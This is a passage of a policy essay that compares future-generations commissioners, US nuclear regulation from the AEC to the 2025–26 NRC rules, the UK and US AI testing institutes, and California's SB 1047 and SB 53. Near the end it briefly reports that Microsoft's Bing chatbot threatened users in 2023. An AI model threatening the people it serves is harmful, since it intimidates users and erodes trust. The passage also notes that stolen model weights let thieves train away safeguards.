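The legitimacy objection is strongest against such a chamber. Members elected by today's voters have the usual reasons to please them, while appointed members can block an elected majority without a mandate of their own. One Knesset member similarly accused Shoham's office of "determining morally what is good and what is bad" instead of providing facts and a range of views.

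Another proposal would leave the decision with elected politicians. A minority of legislators, perhaps a third, could delay a bill that they thought would harm future people until after the next election or until a referendum. Today's voters, rather than the future people affected, would then have the final say. An opposition could also invoke future generations to block any bill it disliked.

Nobody can ask future people what they want, though some of it is easy to guess, such as clean water and a stable climate. Shoham tried to avoid guessing by opposing decisions that would leave later generations with fewer choices. This is a sensible rule for a coastline, which is hard to restore once developers have built on it. It is less helpful when both options reduce later generations' choices. Borrowing to build a flood barrier leaves people with a debt, and not building it may leave them with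 a flooded city.

The uncertainty makes capture easier. Companies and campaigners can each claim that future people need what they themselves want, whether that is new jobs or land left alone. Future people cannot correct them or dismiss a representative who serves somebody else. John has suggested tying public servants' pensions to how well their policies turn out, though he thinks the idea needs more research. This would give officials a personal reason to care about later results, but the people judging those results in the future would have interests of their own.

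The existing offices have mostly answered these objections by choosing causes that also help people alive today. Shoham agreed to speak for living children, Fülöp's office said that protecting the present generation's environment largely served future generations too, and the Welsh commissioners' reports feature today's young people prominently. This approach wins allies and makes an office harder to portray as an enemy of voters. As a result, though, there is very little evidence of such an office persuading a government to impose a substantial burden on people today for the benefit of people who will live much later.

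### The UN Declaration and the European Union

In September 2024, United Nations members adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations. The Welsh commissioner's team helped shape it, and Howe co-wrote a guide to putting it into practice (Jackson, Fernández and colleagues (2024), *Implementation Handbook for the UN Declaration on Future Generations*). Most of the results that Averchenkova and colleagues describe are further promises and networks. Jamaica and the Netherlands lead a group of supportive countries, and a county in California has endorsed the declaration and plans to appoint a local representative. The General Assembly is due to review progress in 2028.

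Passing a law does not guarantee that the government will create the body it requires. The Balearic Islands approved a future generations act in 2023 after a citizens' petition, but the regional government had still not set up the commission required by the act when Averchenkova and colleagues wrote.

The European Union gave one of its commissioners responsibility for intergenerational fairness in 2024, and in autumn 2025 it asked a panel of about 150 randomly chosen citizens for recommendations. The Good Lobby (2026), a European campaign group, described the subject in April as moving up the EU's agenda. This is evidence of attention, which can fade, but it does not yet show that any decision has changed. The EU commissioner is also less independent than the Welsh one, because the commissioner belongs to the executive whose policies the job is meant to influence, and cannot delay a colleague's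 proposal as Shoham could delay a bill.

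## Agencies that both promote and police a technology: nuclear power and AI

Unlike the Welsh commissioner, who can criticise a public body but cannot stop it, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can stop a company from building or running a reactor. Congress created the NRC in 1974 out of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had spent twenty years promoting nuclear power while deciding whether each plant was safe. The AEC's critics thought it too lenient, and many of the NRC's critics now think it too strict. Both complaints matter for the bodies that governments have set up to test frontier AI.

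### A regulator with an industry to build

From 1946 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran a government monopoly on atomic technology, mainly to make weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies in. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change more to fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead than to a shortage of electricity. The AEC was now responsible for making weapons, encouraging commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards.

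Companies needed a lot of encouragement to build nuclear plants, which cost far more than coal or oil plants. Private insurers would cover an accident only up to $60 million, and General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government offered more coverage. Congress added $500 million. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage from a serious accident, but Senator Clinton Anderson did not want to give the industry unlimited coverage and picked the figure rather arbitrarily.

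AEC officials worried that strict rules would scare investors away. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Officials also knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry, so they had a commercial reason to care about safety. They had too little experience with reactors to write general standards, so they judged each application separately, in two steps. A company got a construction permit if the AEC had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely, and an operating licence once it had built the plant and met every requirement. Construction could therefore begin while safety questions were still open.

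### The breeder reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 a group of power companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had much less experience with this type than with water-cooled reactors. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts, told the AEC privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

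In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to its congressional oversight committee only if the committee kept it secret. On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit at that stage, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

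Vance's explanation is unusually direct evidence that promotion affected a safety decision. It does not prove the decision was reckless, because the company had promised further tests and still needed an operating licence. The Supreme Court upheld this two-step licensing procedure in 1961. In October 1966, part of the reactor's fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, but no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped.

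After the dispute, Anderson asked his committee's staff whether Congress should create a separate regulator. They advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. Anderson instead gave the ACRS a permanent basis in law, made its reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three reforms but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to the insurance bill.

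### Cooling tests the AEC kept quiet

By the mid-1960s companies were planning much larger reactors. If one of these lost its cooling water, the fuel might melt through the containment building, the last barrier between the reactor and the public. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pressed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to study the danger, and in 1967 a task force agreed that containment could fail. Public safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which engineers had hardly tested. The AEC nevertheless moved money from research on emergency cooling to breeder reactors.

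In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a model reactor core 9 inches long, let its cooling water escape through a break, and pumped in emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. A real core was 144 inches long and the model differed from it in other ways, so the result warned that a real emergency cooling system might fail but did not prove that it would.

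The AEC tried to keep the tests from the public, and even from the congressional committee, while it wrote interim rules. At the time, power companies and the committee were demanding faster licensing, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder programme. News of the tests got out anyway. The hearings that followed took 135 days, filled more than 22,000 pages and revealed that the AEC's experts disagreed about the rules.

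Limited attention cannot explain this episode, because the AEC understood the problem well enough to hide it. Some other complaints against the agency were weaker. For example, environmentalists attacked it for ignoring the warm water that plants discharged into rivers, but the courts agreed that it had legal power only over radiation. Walker and Wellock, who were historians at the NRC, also credit the AEC's staff with imposing safety requirements that the industry opposed.

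### Why Congress split the AEC

By the early 1970s critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. The industry was unhappy too, because licensing had slowed. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that would license plants faster. President Ford signed the law dividing the AEC in October 1974, and its two successors began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over licensing. A separate research agency took over promotion and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC and the department survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

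People who wanted stricter regulation and people who wanted quicker permits had thus supported the same reform. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that such bargains explain why so many agencies work badly, writing that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective" (quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*).

In Moe's account, the winners of a political fight know that their opponents may soon control the agency being created. They therefore protect it with detailed rules and procedures, which also restrict its own managers. The losers usually have enough votes to demand concessions that make the agency weaker or slower. When Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, unions wanted the Labor Department to run the whole system, but allies of business had research placed in a different department and gave employers a separate commission to appeal to.

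The nuclear hearings partly fit Moe's argument. Anderson secured them as a condition of passing a bill the industry needed, and opponents of nuclear power later used them to contest and delay plants. But Anderson supported nuclear power and wanted the AEC to be more open, not to fail. Almost any awkward procedure could be a sincere attempt at fairness or a concession to opponents, so testing the theory requires evidence of what the procedure's negotiators intended.

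### What investigators found after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment building held. Less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of the 66 million in the reactor.

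President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It found that some of the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" survived at the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. It also found these more specific faults:

- Applicants had to analyse accidents in which one system failed, but not accidents in which two failed independently.
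- If a problem affected many plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and go on licensing plants without solving it.
- The NRC collected reports of mishaps but did not search them for patterns. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had warned 13 months earlier that operators at another plant had wrongly shut off emergency cooling, but no new instructions followed.
- The NRC had only a small staff to supervise the licensing of operators, and many of them had no experience of working in a power plant.

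*Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, compares eight inquiries into the accident. It concludes that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant. The Kemeny commission found that the five NRC commissioners were unclear about their own roles, and it wanted a single administrator to replace them. The GAO backed President Carter's milder plan, which kept the commissioners but gave the chairman more power.

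Congress gave the NRC no duty to promote nuclear power, but the agency inherited the AEC's staff and many of their assumptions. Some of its failures had little to do with promotion, because a regulator with a separate mandate can still prepare for the wrong accident. Regulators and engineers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe and neglected small faults that confused operators could make worse. British pandemic planners made a similar mistake by concentrating on influenza.

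After the accident the NRC stationed at least two inspectors at each plant site, tightened operators' training and opened an office to study mishaps. It also suspended new operating licences until early 1980.

### Blame for accidents but not for delay

Congress and the public will blame the NRC for an accident at a plant it approved. They are much less likely to blame it for pollution from a coal plant that kept running because a reactor opened late. This gives officials a reason to be more cautious than the public interest requires.

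Suppose a new reactor would replace a coal plant whose pollution kills 20 people a year, and that each year the reactor has a one in 100,000 chance of an accident that would kill 10,000. Accidents would then kill an average of 0.1 people a year, or 4 over 40 years of operation. Another year of review that halved the risk of an accident would prevent an average of 2 deaths, but 20 more people would die from the coal plant's pollution in the meantime. Officials would approve the reactor now if they counted every death, but would take the extra year if they expected blame only for accidents.

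The conclusion depends on the accident estimate. If the true risk were one in 5,000 a year, the extra review would save 40 lives and be worth the delay. The case for a faster review is also weaker if the reactor would replace a source cleaner than coal. The NRC has had trouble estimating accident risk. A study it published in 1975 found the risk from reactors very small compared with the risk from fires or dam failures, but critics said it had missed many ways an accident could start. In January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary.

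### How much licensing added to the cost

The owners of Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, applied for a construction permit in 1956 and received an operating licence in 1960. The owners of Seabrook in New Hampshire applied for a construction permit in 1973 and did not receive an operating licence until 1990.

| | Yankee Rowe | Seabrook |
|---|---|---|
| From application to operating licence | 4 years | 17 years |
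| Capacity | 175 megawatts | 1,150 megawatts |
| Construction cost | $39 million | Over $6 billion |
| Cost per kilowatt | About $220 | Over $5,200 |

After adjusting for the more than fourfold rise in consumer prices between 1960 and 1990, Seabrook cost about five times as much per kilowatt. Federal licensing was only one reason for the higher cost. Massachusetts, for instance, refused to help plan an evacuation of the beaches near Seabrook, and the NRC had to change its rules before it could license the plant.

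Researchers disagree about how much regulation contributed to the general rise in nuclear construction costs. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that these costs had risen steeply in the United States but fallen in South Korea, which suggests that high costs are not inherent in the technology. Critics replied that the comparison left out interest paid during construction and relied on Korean figures that nobody had independently checked. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the American increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as supervising workers. Safety rules can add to these indirect costs, but so can poor management and design changes during construction.

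More recent cases also suggest that a licence is often not the main obstacle. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 new reactors, but companies have finished only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those two opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, and most of the delay came after the NRC had approved them. Cheap gas and slow growth in electricity demand made most of the others unattractive.

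Licensing is a heavier burden for a small company with a new design. NuScale spent about $500 million developing its small reactor and preparing its application, and the NRC took roughly six years to certify the design. Yet NuScale's first project collapsed in 2023 because its expected cost had risen and too few towns had agreed to buy the power.

### From the ADVANCE Act to the rules of 2026

Congress tried to speed up licensing with the ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2 and became law in July 2024. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges applicants roughly $300 for each hour its staff spend on a review, so a review that takes 100,000 hours costs about $30 million. The Act lowered the rate for advanced reactors and made it easier for the NRC to hire specialists and pay them more. It also required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would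 not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. These changes gave the NRC a reason to consider the harm caused by delay, but did not make it responsible for how many reactors companies build.

President Trump went further in Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025. He complained that, instead of "efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy", the NRC had tried to shield Americans from the most remote risks. He ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits and reduce the work of the ACRS. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as an instruction to refocus on encouraging nuclear power, a role close to the one Congress took away from the regulator in 1974.

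The NRC was working faster even before it changed its rules. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the planned 27. The new rules came in 2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported on a 553-page proposal in July, and Newsroom America reported on another in September that would also loosen requirements for existing plants.

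The first major rule that the NRC completed under the order lets applicants rely on tests from reactor programmes run by the Department of Energy or the Defense Department (which the administration now calls the Department of War). The NRC presents this as an additional way to show that a design is safe. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) notes that applicants must still meet all of the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one. But the Department of Energy inherited the AEC's promotional work, so the NRC will now give more weight in licensing to evidence from an agency that wants reactors built.

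Eight days later, on 30 October, the NRC finished a rule that aims to settle most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America. In November it limited ACRS reviews to significant safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

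The ACRS could still have reviewed the Detroit breeder under that rule. It is less clear that it could have reviewed the large reactors whose cooling worried it in 1966, because they were bigger versions of a familiar design. The rule allows reviews of emerging safety issues, but someone would first have to recognise the issue, and in 1966 the committee itself did that.

Nobody will know for a long time whether faster licensing has made reactors less safe. If each of about 100 reactors in the United States has a one in 100,000 chance of a severe accident each year, the country would expect one such accident every 1,000 years on average. If the risk became ten times higher, it would still expect only one per century. Changes in licensing times will be visible within a couple of years, so politicians can take credit for speed long before anyone can measure its effect on safety.

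### Two institutes for testing AI

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 and changed its name and mission in 2025. The institutes test frontier AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce |
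| Legal basis | Ministerial decision, with no Act of its own | Executive decision, with no statute of its own |
| Power over companies | None | None |
| Budget | About £66 million a year | $10 million from Congress in 2024 |
| Pay for technical staff | £65,000 to £145,000 | Federal scales, with a usual ceiling of about $195,000 |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 |
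| Earlier name | AI Safety Institute, until February 2025 | AI Safety Institute, until June 2025 |

When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the British institute, he said it would focus on threats such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the American change as a break with regulation. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes CAISI's new approach as putting innovation first and focusing evaluations on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks.

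Lutnick also asked CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI therefore both tests American companies' products and defends those companies' interests abroad. The British institute has a milder version of the same conflict, because its parent department is also responsible for expanding the AI industry. On the day Kyle announced the institute's new name, he also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore using AI in public services. There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding. Because neither institute grants licences, one under this kind of pressure would be more likely to skip a test or withhold a result, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

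*Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) argues that a regulator's relationship with its political overseers affects how it behaves. Both AI institutes sit inside a government department, so ministers could change their missions without asking the legislature. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House proposal of June 2026 would write existing federal AI programmes into law. If the proposal covered CAISI, the institute would be harder to redirect. Legal status would not guarantee that it stayed staffed, since the White House pandemic office also had a basis in law and stood empty for a year.

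### Hiring people who understand the technology

Anderson's staff worried in 1957 that a regulator could not recruit experts, and the problem is worse in AI because companies pay much more than governments. In 2025 leading American developers advertised research jobs with salaries above $300,000, not counting shares. The British institute's top package was £145,000, or about $190,000, even with a special allowance that more than doubled the normal civil service salary of about £69,000.

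Some people accept the lower pay because they want to do public service or work that companies would not let them publish. Many will probably return to industry. They bring useful knowledge, but those who hope for a job at a company may hesitate to embarrass it. Higher public salaries would reduce this risk and cost little compared with the programmes they would support. Paying 100 specialists an extra £100,000 each would cost £10 million a year.

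### What companies can refuse

Neither institute can make a company hand over a model, postpone a release or fix a fault. Mehta notes that CAISI also has no mandate to collect compulsory reports of AI incidents. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under emergency production powers that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the Commerce Department, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto but had not passed them by late 2026. The European Union's AI Office, unlike the two institutes, has legal powers over developers.

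Companies also decide how much access testers get. Mehta proposes weighting hours of safety testing by the tester's independence and access. Full access to a model's internals would have a weight of 1, and the ordinary public interface a weight of 0.2. A fully independent institute that spent 1,000 hours on the public interface would get credit for 200. A company's own team, with full access but an independence score of, say, 0.3, would get 300 for the same number of hours. Mehta says the weights are placeholders, but they illustrate how restricted access can cancel out the advantage of independence.

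In September 2025, OpenAI reported that voluntary testing by CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Because OpenAI wanted those flaws fixed as much as CAISI did, the episode gives little idea of what would happen if an institute found a danger that would take six months to correct while a competitor was about to release a similar model. CAISI does not need a developer's permission to test models that anyone can download, and in the same month it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

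### A separate regulator or a technical body

A regulator with the power to block a release would still be effective when a company's interests differ from the public's. But it would face the Atomic Energy Commission's original difficulty, because nobody yet knows enough to write reliable general standards for frontier AI, which changes faster than reactors did. If it were blamed only for accidents, it might also hold back useful medical or scientific systems for too long. Companies might tell it less than they tell a body that cannot punish them.

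The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is a useful precedent for a technical body without enforcement powers. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) overruled it on the Detroit breeder reactor and tried to keep its advice secret. Ten years later, with permanent legal status and public reports, the committee helped persuade the AEC to investigate core meltdowns, but the AEC still cut the research.

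The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot write or enforce safety rules for airlines, but it has strong powers of investigation. It can demand evidence, it publishes its findings, and the transport secretary must reply to its recommendations. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, also had a duty to promote aviation until Congress removed that duty in 1996, after a fatal crash. The board mostly investigates accidents after they happen, whereas an AI institute would need access to an AI system before its release.

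Mehta proposes a similar division of work. Companies would report dangerous abilities and security breaches to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, and CAISI would do the technical evaluation. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot and later become law. Keeping both bodies in one department would help them coordinate, but would leave both under a commerce secretary whose job includes promoting American industry.

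The strongest case is for giving the institutes a legal right to obtain models and information, and a duty to publish their findings as far as security allows. They would then no longer depend on companies' consent, and the law would not need general standards, which nobody can yet write. These powers would not be enough if a company could still release a model after an institute reported severe danger. A government that considers such a danger plausible also needs an authority that can stop a release and sits outside the department that promotes AI. That authority should have a duty to publish how long its decisions take and what is lost through delay.

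## California's frontier AI bills of 2024 and 2025

Neither the British nor the American AI institute can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden such releases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The Democratic state senator Scott Wiener wrote both. Because the author, the governor and the subject stayed the same, the differences between the two texts are good evidence of what it took to enact a law.

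### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Under the fuller text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill would also have barred developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

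Developers already have a duty under negligence law to take reasonable care that their products do not injure people. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, therefore argue that the bill mostly clarified an existing standard. Its main addition was that it would have let the attorney general sue over an imminent threat to public safety, whereas negligence cases usually begin after someone has been harmed.

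### The campaign against the bill

The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Opposition had grown by the final votes in August, which *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki gives as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

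Google, OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz fought the bill. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reports that more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed it, and that a Senate analysis listed over three times as many opponents as supporters. San Francisco Public Press later counted 165 opponents. Olson's theory predicts this imbalance. A supporter of the bill at the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, told Pluribus News that investors had mobilised a network of AI companies.

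Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, also opposed the bill, writing to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Critics also feared the bill would harm open models, which anyone can download and modify, because a developer cannot control what others do with them. The industry was divided. After Wiener accepted several of its amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and Elon Musk endorsed it.

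Polls on the bill produced opposite results depending on who sponsored them. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken appropriate precautions, and found 59 per cent in support and 20 per cent opposed. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told its respondents that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying state bureaucrats and that jobs might leave the state. It found 28 per cent in support and 46 per cent opposed. The 31-point gap in support suggests that most people had no settled view of the bill, as one would expect from rational ignorance. Californians probably liked the general idea of safety testing, but neither poll shows that many would have based their vote on it.

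### The veto and the expert panel

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on the large models even when people used them for basic tasks. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

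The first objection cannot have been decisive, because SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue test that exempts even more companies from its main duties. The second objection better explains the veto, since SB 53 requires much less of developers. Newsom may also have worried about driving away an industry that the state's economy relies on. The head of Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, had predicted the veto for that reason. The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each chamber, but the bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of that.

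Newsom then appointed a panel led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had co-founded an AI company. The panel's June 2025 report nevertheless recommended public safety disclosures, incident reports, broader whistleblower protection and independent third-party assessments. It also advised against size-based exemptions for developers, since small companies can build risky models too.

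### How SB 53 differs

Wiener based SB 53 on the panel's report. The table compares SB 1047, as the legislature passed it, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs, plus some modified versions | Over 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning |
| Companies covered | Every developer of such a model | Every such developer for basic duties, but only those with revenue above $500 million for most others |
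| Before release | Test for critical harm, add safeguards, and do not release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model, in which large developers summarise their risk assessments |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No new liability for harm, but large developers must follow their own published safety framework |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
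| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Changing the computing threshold | A state agency, from 2027 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

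SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first offence would have been $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, compared with $1 million under SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day. But SB 1047's largest penalties applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, whereas SB 53 allows a fine whenever a large developer breaks a promise in its own framework. SB 53 fines companies for breaching their duties and leaves victims free to sue for their injuries, so San Francisco Public Press misread the law when it divided the $1 million by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life.

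The final bill was also weaker than the version Wiener was promoting in July. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped yearly outside audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed protections for contractors who report dangers and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

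A smaller change, to the rules on reporting theft, may matter as much. The July version of the bill would have required companies to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft could create a safety risk. Under the final law they must report it only if it leads to death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that theft is dangerous in itself because a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. If the authorities learn of a theft only after someone is hurt, they cannot act in time to prevent that harm.

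With these changes, the bill passed easily. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. San Francisco Public Press reports an Assembly vote of 57 to 7, while FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 in favour, perhaps because Assembly members can add their votes after a roll call.

### Capture or better drafting

Several of the cuts meet two of the tests for industry influence, because they moved the text in the direction companies wanted and came after companies had objected. There is also evidence that the change on audits went against expert advice, since the governor's own panel had recommended independent assessment. Nobody has said publicly who asked for which cut. Wiener's spokesman said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics took part in the talks, but the senator's office declined to explain individual changes.

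The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted 60 days to correct violations before any fine, and fewer reports on the risks of models that developers use internally, but SB 53 grants neither. They also complained that the bill ignored dangerous models from small companies, yet the higher revenue threshold exempts more of those companies. From Stigler's theory, we would expect rules that keep out new competitors, but SB 53 puts most of the burden on the largest developers.

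Anthropic, the only major developer to support SB 53 publicly, said the law would formalise what it and several rivals already did. It also argued that without a law, competition might push developers to disclose less. DuPont had a similar reason to support limits on CFCs in 1986, and neither company's support is evidence of regulatory capture.

Registered supporters of SB 53 far outnumbered opponents, almost the reverse of the position on SB 1047. The committee's analysis names 56 supporters, including trade unions, parents' groups and the University of California, and only nine opponents, although the youth group Encode is listed under three names and some groups had not had time to respond to the latest changes. Public opinion can hardly have shifted that far in a year, but the new bill would cost companies less, so they had less reason to organise against it.

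Bad drafting in SB 1047 is a more favourable explanation for the changes in SB 53, but only a partial one. Kohler and Klaus say that the original SB 1047 included unnecessary perjury penalties and unfamiliar wording that alarmed developers of open models. Wiener fixed much of this before the veto. For example, the June 2024 version required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, while the final version required only "reasonable care". Critics still had a fair point about audits, because auditors would have had to judge companies against practices the field had not yet agreed on. But SB 53 originally addressed this by delaying audits until 2030, so deleting them altogether was a concession rather than a correction. The change on stolen weights was also a concession, because it reduced the information available to the state without making the law clearer.

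### What researchers have found about capture

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems governments discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews are a useful record of what insiders suspected at the time, but they cannot show that any particular rule changed.

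In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower idea, information capture, in which companies dominate a regulator by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenter while holding comment length constant.

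Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. They add that citing so few sources fits poorly with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

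This is weak evidence against capture in general. A company can persuade an official with unpublished data, or with a threat to move elsewhere, without citing anything. Many of the 40 consultations never led to a rule, so the researchers could not measure any comment's effect. Public comments are also the most visible channel of influence, but the decisive changes to SB 53 came out of private talks.

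### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, which nearly 100 experts published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in what AI can do may leave them unprepared. In his veto message, Newsom took both sides of the dilemma, rejecting the idea of waiting for a catastrophe but asking for empirical evidence first.

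*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof can prevent governments from ever obtaining the proof. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, for instance, the company fixed the problem but never published what had gone wrong. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before exploding on its tenth launch.

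Casper and colleagues' solution depends on distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence.

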